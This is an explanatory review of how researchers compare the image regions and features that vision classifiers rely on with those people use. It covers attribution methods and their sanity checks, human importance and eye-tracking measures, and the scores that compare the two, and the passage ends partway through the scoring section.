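# Do vision networks rely on the same image features as people? Human comparisons and sanity checks

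## What would it mean for a network and a person to rely on the same features?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows. Nearly all of today's classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs. They mostly give pictures of ordinary objects the same names as people do, but a network and a person can agree on a name for different reasons. Researchers who compare human and machine vision investigate whether the two use the same evidence in the picture.

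CLIP, a network that names a picture by choosing the text label that fits it best, correctly identifies a photograph of a water ouzel, a small bird that feeds in streams. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) traced the answer to the water around the bird. Its method groups similar patches of the picture, removes one group at a time from the computation, and measures how far the fit between picture and label drops. A person would almost certainly rely on the bird, and probably on its head. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data from a game in which players marked the parts of a photograph they thought mattered for recognising the object. On animals, they tended to mark parts of the face.

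In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) removed the insect from a photograph, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, still labelled what remained "insect". When they kept the insect and blacked out everything else, the network labelled the image incorrectly.

It is harder to say how common such cases are. Agarwal and colleagues sorted CLIP's mistakes on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and attributed only 9.1% of them to the background. They attributed 46.6% to confusion between look-alikes, such as a siamang and a chimpanzee. But a count of mistakes excludes pictures like the ouzel, which the network classified correctly by using the background, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish them from other correct answers.

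### What a classifier learns

A neural network turns a picture into a label through a long series of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers that each work on the results of the one before. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, start out random. A training program runs the network on batches of labelled photographs and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the scores of the right labels. The procedure doesn't mark which part of a photograph the label refers to. As Xiao and colleagues point out, any correlation between pictures and labels that holds up on new pictures can improve performance. If ouzels nearly always appear with running water, training will reward the network for using the water to identify them.

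Learned features are numbers inside the network that rise when some pattern is present in the picture. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) uses the term for the values just before the last layer, and its version of ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. For each class, the last layer multiplies every value by its own weight for that class and adds up the products, and the network picks the class with the largest total. One feature can therefore count towards several classes. Singla and colleagues found one that seems to respond to mountains. They call it a core feature for "volcano" and "valley", because mountains are part of the object, and a spurious feature for "marmot", "ski" and "Alpine ibex", because mountains tend to accompany the object without being part of it.

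"Feature" can also mean, more loosely, a visible property, such as an ear, a striped coat, or a patch of water. A person has no last layer to inspect, so a person and a network could rely on the same feature only in this looser sense.

Most of the networks in these comparisons are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture, so a unit in an early layer responds only to a small area. These areas widen from layer to layer, and only units deep in the network respond to much of the scene. A vision transformer first cuts the picture into a grid of square patches (14 rows of 14 in the version of CLIP that named the ouzel). Each layer then computes attention weights, which set how much each patch draws on every other, so distant parts of the picture can affect one another from the first layer. Many vision transformers also have an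 extra entry, the class token, which gathers information from all the patches, and the final layer computes the label from that token.

### Where, what and how

A network or a person relies on a feature if they do worse without it. Singla and colleagues tested networks by adding noise to parts of images, since noise over a region that a network does not use should leave its answers unchanged. When they added noise over a background feature in photographs of three-toed sloths, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 97% to 32%, while a vision transformer's fell only from 88% to 83%. Noise anywhere in an image lowers accuracy somewhat, so for their general comparisons of networks they also measured the effect of noise on the object. People can be tested in the same way, by hiding part of a picture and checking whether they can still name what it shows.

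The sloth experiment concerns *where* the important information is. For current networks, most of it is on the object, but not all. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) moved objects onto plain backgrounds, and accuracy dropped by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When they painted out the object and left only the background, six representative networks still named the missing object 13.3% of the time, choosing from a thousand possible names. Nearby objects also matter. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that modern networks score 5 to 11 points lower when an object appears beside something unusual, such as a skateboard with a cat instead of a person. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear.

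Knowing which part of an image a network relied on does not tell us what kind of information it used from that part. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a network that labels a bird "northern flicker". A heat map of the important regions highlights the head, with its black eye and red stripe. The heat map would be the same whether the network used the stripe's colour, its shape, or both.

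Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, define three candidate features. Shape is the information in contours and spatial arrangement, from the overall outline down to the form of single parts. Texture is repeated pattern and fine surface detail, and colour is chromatic information independent of both. They also warn against treating a preference for a feature as reliance on it. If a network classifies a picture with the outline of a boat and the texture of a chair as "chair", the reason may be that the texture fills the whole frame, including the background. The same network might lose little accuracy on ordinary photographs with the texture smoothed out.

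Observers can also differ in *how* they combine the pieces into a decision. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square patches show, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Only the arrangement distinguishes the two pictures. Two vision transformers with almost equal accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%, named both pictures of a pair correctly 24% and 78% of the time, respectively. BagNet, introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019), was built to collect evidence from small squares, 33 pixels on a side, and ignore how they are arranged. Its top five guesses still include the right label for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. So a person and BagNet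 could both use the wolf's face, take the same eyes and fur from it, and still differ, because BagNet's decision doesn't depend on whether the eyes are above the muzzle.

A network can also combine features wrongly even when it detects them correctly. Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto mismatched backgrounds and found pictures in which many patches of a vision transformer pointed to the correct object, but the final answer was wrong.

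Fel and colleagues address two of these questions, "where" and "how". The "what" question should be treated separately because most of the evidence about shape and texture concerns it, and heat maps reveal almost nothing about it.

### What draws human attention

People grasp the general meaning of a scene in an instant, but they see sharply only in a small area at the centre of gaze, so they have to move their eyes to inspect the rest. Psychologists describe locations as competing to be looked at next on a priority map, a kind of mental chart of the visual field, and the location with the highest priority usually wins. *Terms of debate*, a set of consensus definitions for the field, lists several influences on that map: how much a thing stands out, what the observer is trying to do, what the observer has attended to before, and where the scene suggests things will be. *Visual Selection*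 gives the example of a bright flashing light, which attracts the attention of someone who had no intention of looking at it. A driver who keeps watching the road and ignores the billboards is directing attention by a goal.

Some preferences hold across many tasks. *Faces in scenes attract rapid saccades* reviews eye-tracking work in which people looked at faces first and for longer than at inanimate objects. Viewers' goals then direct their gaze. In *Top-down influence on gaze patterns in the presence of social features*, first fixations tended to land on heads under every instruction, and viewers who had to count objects turned to the relevant areas only after the second fixation. Living things also attract more attention than other objects. In 2,619 photographs that contained both, Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, measured an average fixation density of 0.45 on animate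 regions and 0.37 on inanimate ones. People also tend to look towards the middle of a picture even when the relevant content is at the edge, which complicates every comparison with a network.

Gaze is therefore an imperfect guide to what a person needed. People may look at a face that had no bearing on their answer. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) observe in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* that people can often categorise a scene before moving their eyes.

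The same paper distinguishes between dark areas on a network's map and dark areas on a map of human gaze. A standard convolutional network has no selective attention and processes the entire picture, so a dark area on its map received as much processing as a bright one but did not contribute to the label. A dark area on a human gaze map is one that the viewer never inspected closely.

### Two meanings of "saliency"

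In psychology, a thing is salient if it stands out from its surroundings by colour, brightness or orientation. *Neurochemistry of Visual Attention* describes a saliency map as combining these signals into one chart of where attention will go, and a priority map as adding the observer's goals. In machine learning, a saliency map usually shows how important each part of an image was to a network's output. Papers that compare people with networks often need both senses, and Fel and colleagues use the same word for both human and network measurements.

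Some programs are designed only to predict where people will look. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) tested six of them. Four had learned from recordings of human attention, and their maps depended largely on distance from the centre of the frame. The other two computed local contrast in brightness. None of these maps explains how a classifier arrives at a label.

Separate names keep these things apart:

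- An *attribution map* is a heat map that scores each part of a picture by its importance to a network's output.
- A *human importance map* shows the parts that people need, choose or report using when they recognise what a picture shows.
- A *fixation map* is a smoothed map of where people's eyes rested.
- *Attention weights* are the numbers, described above, that a network computes while running. They set what each region contributes to the next step, which may differ from its importance to the final label. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, raw attention weights were among the poorest guides to the regions on which CLIP's accuracy depended.

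### Faithful and plausible

An attribution map is *faithful* if it reflects what the network used, and *plausible* if it looks right to people. If one map of the ouzel photograph highlights the bird and another highlights the stream, most people would find the first more convincing. But the second is the faithful one if CLIP relied on the water. When a network does use the object, one map can be both faithful and plausible.

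Agarwal and colleagues present evidence that their own method is both plausible and faithful. For plausibility, they show that its maps cover a whole slug, or exactly the digits of a digital clock, where rival methods highlight scattered fragments. For faithfulness, they replace the highest-scoring pixels with noise, a few at a time, and record how quickly accuracy falls. Their method does well on both tests, but a method could easily pass one and fail the other.

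Even an attribution map that correctly shows where a network looks can mislead people about which features it uses there. Achtibat and colleagues note that attribution maps for birds almost always point to the head or upper body, whatever the species. Anyone who expects the head to matter will accept such a map and assume the network uses the features they themselves associate with that bird. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) identifies this guesswork as the danger, because what people think the network uses can then differ from what it does use.

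An attribution map that closely resembles a human importance map is plausible almost by definition. The resemblance is evidence about the network only if the map is also faithful, which requires a separate test.

### Why the match matters

The most practical reason to compare is to catch accidental cues. Singla and colleagues describe a network that used text markers on chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. Another network, for pneumonia, had learned to recognise hospital systems, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals. Human practice is a rough standard here, because context is sometimes the right evidence. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, show a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without its owners in the picture, and a cheetah in snow, where the background wrongly suggests a snow leopard.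 The match also matters for interpreting networks. Müller and colleagues cite evidence that people lose trust in a network that uses image areas that make no sense to them, even when it performs no worse. Neuroscientists also use networks as models of human vision, and *Teaching deep networks to see shape* reports a key criticism of that practice, that good performance may be deceptive. A network that names objects as well as people do, but from different evidence, is of little use for explaining how people do it.

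## How can we tell which parts of an image a network relies on?

The most direct method is occlusion. A program covers one small patch of the picture, for instance with plain grey, runs the network again, and records how far the score for the chosen class falls. It repeats this for every part of the picture.

importance of patch p = S(x) − S(x with p covered)

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, and S is the score the network's last layer gives to one class. A large drop means the score depended heavily on what the patch covered, while a negative value means that what it covered had been lowering the score.

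Occlusion can miss parts of an image that the network relies on. If a dog's face and its tail are each enough for the label, covering either one changes little, so both get a low score. Occlusion may also give a high score to parts the network didn't use, because a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in its training data. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the example of a network that tells camels from cows. Covering the sky with one colour might change its answer even if the sky played no part in the original one.

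### Gradients

Most other methods leave the picture uncovered and use the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value changes very slightly:

gradient for pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

The computation, called backpropagation, starts at the score and works back through the layers to the pixels, so a single pass gives a value for every pixel. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to turn these values into a map, which is to ignore their signs and keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel.

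The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to it. *Gradient times input* is meant to estimate that contribution. It multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ, so a pixel with a value near zero gets little credit even if the score is sensitive to it.

Both methods fail where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with one input, whose output equals the input up to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give the input no credit, although the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

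Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, needs a baseline, a picture that stands for the absence of information and is often all black. The method fades from the baseline x′ to the real picture x, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real picture. In the tiny network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the attributions always add up to the difference between the score for the picture and the score for the baseline, a property they call completeness. In practice the method needs between 20 and 300 gradient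 computations per picture.

### A worked example

A model with two inputs, f(x) = 2a − 3b, is simple enough to check by hand. At a = 4 and b = 1, its output is 8 − 3 = 5.

| Method | Attribution to a | Attribution to b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | −3 | 5 |

The gradient is the model's two coefficients, whatever the input, and b's is larger in size, so b ranks first. Gradient times input ranks a first, because a added 8 to the output and b subtracted only 3. Both rankings are correct, because a small change to b would move the output more than the same change to a, but a contributed more to the current output.

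Integrated gradients gives the same attributions as gradient times input here because a linear model has the same gradient at every point on the path, so the average gradient for each input is its coefficient. The attributions sum to 5, which equals f(4, 1) − f(0, 0), as completeness requires.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives a different result for linear models, with an extra factor of one half. In this example, that would give 4 and −1.5, which sum to 2.5, half the real change in the output. The extra factor comes from a mistaken α inside the integral. The gradient at every point on the path is the weight w, but the printed derivation has wα, and α averages one half between 0 and 1. A constant factor doesn't change the pattern of a map, so the paper's argument about linear models still holds.

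The baseline matters more. With a baseline of a = 3 and b = 1, integrated gradients returns 2 for a and 0 for b, because b now equals its baseline value. For the same reason, a pure black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline. If a network identified a northern flicker by its black eye, this map could fail to highlight the eye.

### Cleaning up the map

Raw gradient maps tend to look like scattered specks. *SmoothGrad* makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, computes a map for every copy, and averages them:

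SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) × Σ E(x + εₙ)

E can be any of the methods above, and εₙ is the noise added to copy n. For the linear model, SmoothGrad applied to the gradient returns 2 and −3 again, because noise in the input doesn't change that model's gradient. SmoothGrad changes the result only where the gradient varies between nearly identical pictures.

*Guided backpropagation* changes the backward pass itself. Between layers, many networks apply a function called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation sends a signal back through a ReLU only if the number going forward was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the returning signal to be positive, and otherwise sets it to zero:

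signal sent back = R if f > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

Here f is the number passed forward and R is the signal coming back. Suppose we rewrite the two-input model as 2 × ReLU(a) − 3 × ReLU(b). At the same inputs, its output is still 5 and its gradients are still 2 and −3, but guided backpropagation returns 2 and 0, so the map no longer shows the influence of b. Wang and colleagues call this inability to show negative influence a clear drawback. The maps look crisp and convincing, but Adebayo and colleagues found that they hardly change when random numbers replace the learned weights.

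*Grad-CAM* works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer has many channels, and each one records, on a coarse grid, where some pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid to get a weight for the channel, adds up the weighted channels, and discards negative totals:

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ), where wₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over the grid

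Aₖ is the grid of values in channel k. Stretched over the picture, the result is a soft blob showing roughly where the evidence for the class lies. It can't show detail finer than one grid cell. Units this deep in a network also respond to a wide area of the image, so pixels outside a bright cell may have mattered too.

### Attention weights and attention rollout

Researchers sometimes treat a vision transformer's attention weights as a ready-made map of the parts of an image it relies on. They usually use the weights the class token gives to each patch in the last layer.

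A high attention weight on a patch need not mean that the patch has a large effect on the output. The weight multiplies a list of values computed from the patch, and if those values are close to zero, or later computations don't use them, the patch contributes almost nothing. Values from one patch can also cancel those from another. A patch's position becomes misleading too. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) point out in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that each layer mixes information between positions, so by the last layers the entry for a patch of sky may carry much information about a bird elsewhere in the image. Each layer also adds its result to its input, so information can bypass attention altogether.

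Abnar and Zuidema designed *attention rollout* to deal with the mixing and the bypass. A layer usually has several sets of attention weights, called heads, and rollout first averages them into one matrix, Aₗ. It then blends that matrix half and half with the identity matrix I, which represents each position keeping its own information. Finally it multiplies the results for all n layers:

rollout = Âₙ × … × Â₂ × Â₁, where Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

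If one patch passes 0.2 of its information to another, which passes 0.5 to the class token in the next layer, that route carries 0.1. Rollout adds up all such routes.

They tested rollout on text. A six-layer transformer had to predict whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural, and they measured how much the probability of the right answer changed when they blanked out each word. Attention weights in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, and rollout had 0.71. On a second model, which judged the sentiment of sentences, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for attention weights and 0.13 for rollout.

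Rollout still ignores the values that the attention weights multiply. It also doesn't depend on the class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat it gives the same map for "dog" as for "cat". *AtMan* (2023) compared rollout with a method that alters attention and measures the effect on the output. Rollout's average precision at picking out objects in photographs was 43.6, against 65.5 for the other method. The test was hard for rollout because the model generated text, and rollout was designed for a different kind of transformer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) appropriately interprets rollout as describing only the flow implied by the attention weights, not what happens to the network's internal values.

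### How much the choice of method matters

These methods can disagree even about a function we fully understand. Sundararajan and colleagues consider one that returns the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs on in every possible order and averages their effects, gives each input half the credit. Occlusion gives each input a score of 1, because setting either to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring integrated gradients to Shapley-Shubik here is somewhat subjective.

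On real networks, different attribution methods produce very different maps. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) applied 12 attribution methods to 11 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. They put the maps for 200 photographs on a common scale and measured the distance between pairs of maps. Maps from different methods applied to the same network differed far more than maps from the same method applied to separately trained copies of a network.

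The comparison is somewhat uneven because Muzellec and colleagues trained only the final layer of each network and froze the rest, so the copies may have shared nearly all their weights. Networks trained separately from the start could well differ more. Some disagreement between methods is also expected, since a gradient and a gradient times input measure different things. But the result shows that changing the method can produce a different map of the same network.

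*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six explanation methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the map.

The claim "the network looks at the head" is therefore incomplete, because it names neither the method nor the class. A complete version would be "according to Grad-CAM, this network's evidence for 'northern flicker' lies mostly around the head." Anyone comparing two networks has to use the same method and settings for both, and should check whether another method ranks them the same way. The same applies to comparisons with people, because the choice of method alone could raise or lower an alignment score.

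Agreement between methods would be some evidence that they are right, but it wouldn't prove it, because several of them use the same gradients and could share the same fault. A stronger test needs images for which we already know which parts the network relies on.

### A test with a known answer

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built such a test. Each picture in their BlockMNIST dataset consists of two squares, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a pattern of lines that is the same in every picture, so it carries no information about the label. The networks they trained reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the line pattern changed almost none of their answers. A faithful map should therefore highlight only the digit, but the gradient maps highlighted both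 squares.

Shah and colleagues call the cause *feature leakage*. In half of the dataset, the digit is where this picture has the line pattern, so the network has learned to respond to digit strokes in both places. The gradient reflects how the score would change if pixels changed, and adding digit-like strokes to the line pattern would change the score. To test this explanation, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients of networks trained on it highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern, as the explanation predicts.

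They also proved a version of the result for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer. Such a network can classify every example correctly and still have gradients that are equally large everywhere the signal could appear and zero elsewhere. A map of these gradients would show where informative features occur across the dataset, but not where they are in a given image.

Like plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and occlusion all highlighted the uninformative square. So did layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backwards through the layers by fixed rules.

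For photographs, where nobody knows the right answer, Shah and colleagues used a measure they call DiffROAR. They ranked the pixels of every picture by the size of their gradients and made two new datasets, one keeping only the top k per cent of pixels and the other only the bottom k per cent. Then they trained a fresh network on each:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

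If large gradients mark the informative pixels, the difference should be positive. For ordinary ResNets on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever less than about 40% of the pixels were kept, meaning that the pixels the gradients ranked lowest were more useful. On simpler pictures, gradients did better than chance for house numbers but not for items of clothing. The measure assumes that the fresh networks learn the same features as the original, so the test with a known answer is stronger evidence.

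Networks did much better with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly in whatever way most misleads the network, so that it learns to resist such changes. On BlockMNIST, their gradients highlighted only the digit. In a DiffROAR test of three further architectures with 20% of the pixels kept, the differences were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points with ordinary training and about 15 with adversarial training.

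Bhalla and colleagues later attributed much of the trouble to the networks themselves, arguing that an ordinary network's scores shift when irrelevant regions are removed. This would help explain why occlusion, which uses no gradients, also highlighted the line pattern, since a network's score can change while its answer stays the same. They propose a procedure that alternates between estimating which regions are irrelevant and tuning the network to tolerate their removal. The resulting maps matched the known answers well, but they describe the tuned network, which only approximates the original.

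Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation for the success of adversarial training. Some small changes to a photograph produce another realistic photograph, while others produce an unrealistic image. An ordinary network can be sensitive to both kinds of change, and its gradient mixes them. Robust networks are relatively insensitive to the unrealistic changes, so their gradients point mainly to the informative parts of the picture. In the paper's experiments, networks with more of this relative insensitivity tended to have more natural-looking gradients.

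Two more papers confirmed the leakage on BlockMNIST using integrated gradients, and both reduced it by changing the network. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) added a penalty during training. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) started with a network that had 99.17% accuracy and a leakage score of 3.597. Further training on 20 cleaned pictures lowered the score to 2.929, and the paper's own method of editing the network lowered it further.

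None of these remedies makes the map of an unmodified network more trustworthy. They also complicate comparisons with people. If an adversarially trained network's maps look more human, the network may rely on parts of the image closer to the ones people use, or its gradients may show more clearly what it relies on.

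## How can we tell which parts people rely on, and how are the two compared?

We can't compute gradients for a person. Occlusion works on people too, but covering every part of a picture in turn takes a great many trials, so most human maps use data that is easier to collect, such as where people look or which parts they pick out as important.

### Eye tracking

In free viewing, people look at pictures with no task while a tracker records their gaze. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes a standard collection in which 39 people viewed each of 300 photographs for two seconds, usually long enough for four to six fixations per person. To turn fixations into a map, researchers replace each one with a blurred spot and add the spots together. Each spot's width is usually set by one degree of visual angle, which roughly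 matches the area people see sharply and allows for error in the tracker.

When people view a picture without a task, a fixation map shows what attracted their gaze, which may not be what they needed to name the object. Instructions can bring what people look at closer to what they need. *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of people who viewed pictures freely, searched them for a named object, or looked for whatever stood out most.

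A map of fixation locations also leaves out how long each fixation lasts. *Human versus Computer Vision* found that the groups it compared mostly looked at the same places, but museum visitors over 75 fixated 23% longer and made 17% fewer fixations than those aged 19 to 34.

Eye tracking is expensive, so the SALICON dataset used the computer mouse instead. People moved a cursor over a blurred picture to wherever they wanted to look. This produced maps for about 10,000 pictures, but they have the same weakness as maps from free viewing, because people had no task.

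### Sharpening a blurred picture

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed online workers a blurred photograph and a question about it, such as how many players were visible. The workers rubbed the picture with the mouse to sharpen the parts that would help them answer.

Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers saw only the question and sometimes stopped too early, for example after finding two players and missing a third. The second version also gave them the answer, and asked them to sharpen as little as possible while still letting someone else answer. The third added the original, sharp photograph. New people then answered the questions using the partly sharpened pictures. They got 75.2% right with pictures from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, compared with 80.0% with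 the original photographs. The third version probably did worst because workers who could already see everything had to imagine what someone else would need. The researchers chose the second version and collected maps for almost 60,000 pairs of questions and pictures.

The 78.7% means that the sharpened regions, together with the blurred surroundings, were nearly sufficient for answering, but not that all of them were necessary. Das and colleagues point out that if a cat is enough to answer "What animal is present?", so is any larger region that contains the cat. They also doubt that a smallest necessary region can be defined in pixels, since people could probably still answer with a few random pixels blacked out.

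### Two guessing games

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) introduced Clicktionary, an online game for two people. The "teacher" sees a photograph 300 pixels wide, and the "student" sees a blank canvas. As the teacher drags the mouse, squares of the photograph, each 18 pixels wide, appear on the canvas until the student types the name of the object. Once the teacher starts, the squares keep coming, and each has to appear close to the one before, so the teacher can't scatter them. The importance map is the average number of squares that pairs placed over each pixel.

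Players agreed closely with one another. When the researchers split them into random halves, the two halves' average maps had a rank correlation of 0.88 in an experiment with 46 players and 0.79 in one with 14. But the maps correlated only weakly with two estimates of gaze, at 0.14 for SALICON's mouse maps and 0.03 for the output of a program that predicts fixations. The parts people show someone else to identify an object apparently differ from the parts that attract their own gaze.

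Clicktionary needed two players at once, which limited it to a few hundred pictures. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) replaced the student with a neural network and called the new game ClickMe. Fel and colleagues identify the network as VGG16, an older convolutional classifier. Players saw the object's name above a picture and painted over the parts they thought most informative, while the network tried to recognise the object from those parts alone. A round ended when the right label was among the network's top five guesses, or after seven seconds. The network succeeded in about half the rounds. Faster successes earned more points, and the top scorers won gift cards. The game attracted 1,235 players, who made 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet pictures, or about 2.4 per picture.

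Using a network as the partner could have distorted the ClickMe maps. Players had a reason to paint whatever VGG16 recognised, and if they had learned what it recognised best, the maps would partly record what a network relies on. Comparing other networks with the maps would then be circular. Linsley and colleagues argue that players didn't adapt in this way. The average player saw 380 pictures from 1,000 categories and had no information about how the painted regions reached the network. The 200 most frequent players succeeded in 53.64% of rounds in the first half of their games and 53.61% in the second, so they didn't get better at helping the network. On ten pictures that appeared in both games, the ClickMe and Clicktionary maps had a correlation of 0.59, about as high as the correlation between two separate runs of Clicktionary.

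This is good evidence against learning, though ten pictures is a small sample. VGG16 could still have influenced the maps in a subtler way, because it also determined when a round stopped. The player chose what to paint first, but if VGG16 recognised a dog from the muzzle after two seconds, the map would show only the muzzle. If it failed to recognise the picture, the player would paint for the full seven seconds. So how much of an object a ClickMe map covers depends partly on how easy the picture was for VGG16.

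### Hiding parts and rating patches

These games record which parts people believe are important. The Bubbles method, which Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced in 2001, measures which parts help them. On each trial, a mask hides the picture except for a few randomly placed holes, and the person tries to recognise what is there. After many trials, the researcher computes for each location:

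accuracy at location i = correct trials with i visible ÷ all trials with i visible

In Bubbles, a location helped recognition if the person's accuracy when it was visible is well above their overall accuracy. Bubbles is the closest human counterpart to occlusion because it doesn't depend on the person's opinion of which parts matter. However, Linsley and colleagues note that methods of this kind typically need thousands of trials per person, even for faces and other objects that vary little in shape.

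An easier test starts from an existing map and reveals the picture in order of importance. Linsley and colleagues briefly showed partly hidden pictures to 120 people, who had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. Those who saw the parts ranked highest by ClickMe reached their best accuracy with 40% of the important region visible, which was 6% of the picture's pixels. Those who saw the parts ranked highest by SALICON reached it only when the whole picture was visible. So the parts that ClickMe maps highlight are enough for recognition, at least for telling animals from other things. Telling one breed of dog from another may require different parts.

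Researchers can also ask people for ratings. Langlois and colleagues took 144 overlapping circular patches from each of 25 pictures, and nine people rated how "recognizable" or "informative" each patch was on a six-point scale. A clearly visible lamp might get a high rating even if it didn't help people name the scene.

### How well the human measures agree

Langlois and colleagues compared six measures on the same 25 pictures: the patch ratings, the three kinds of eye tracking, and two tasks with a small red dot. In one task, people judged whether the dot had moved between two showings of a picture. In the other, each person placed the dot from memory, and the next person had to remember that new position. Over a chain of 20 people, the dots drifted towards landmarks in the scene.

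Correlations between the resulting maps ranged from 0.14 to 0.86. Maps from the three kinds of eye tracking correlated most strongly with each other, at 0.72 to 0.86, while maps from the memory task correlated with them at only 0.14 to 0.17.

Measurement noise can't explain these low figures. Split-half reliability measures how well maps from two random halves of the participants agree, adjusted to the full sample size. It was 0.63 for the memory task and 0.87 to 0.92 for eye tracking. Two measures of the same thing with those reliabilities should correlate at roughly √(0.63 × 0.88) ≈ 0.74. People must therefore use different parts of the picture in different tasks, so no single map can represent "what people use". For a claim about recognition, Clicktionary, ClickMe and Bubbles are more relevant than free viewing.

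### Scoring the match

Five scores are common, and a picture with four regions can show how they differ. Suppose the human map gives the regions values of 10, 3, 2 and 1, and the network's map gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Two of the scores need individual fixations instead of a human map, so suppose also that a new viewer fixates the first and third regions.

| Score | How it works | Result | Perfect score |
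|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | Compares the order of the regions | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | Compares the values, ignoring overall brightness and contrast | 0.89 | 1 |
| KL divergence | Treats both maps as probabilities and measures the mismatch | 0.10 | 0 |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Share of pairs in which a fixated region outranks an unfixated one | 0.75 | 1 |
| NSS (normalised scanpath saliency) | Average map value at the fixations, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.45 | No fixed maximum |

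For regions with human values hᵢ and network values nᵢ, the Pearson correlation is:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(nᵢ − n̄) ÷ √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(nᵢ − n̄)²)

The bars mark averages. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. It is perfect here because both maps rank the regions in the same order, although the human map is much more concentrated on the first region. Das and colleagues chose a rank correlation because a simple setting can make a network's attention weights more concentrated or more diffuse without changing their order.

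For KL divergence, each map is first divided by its total, which gives a human share qᵢ and a network share pᵢ for each region:

KL = Σ qᵢ × ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

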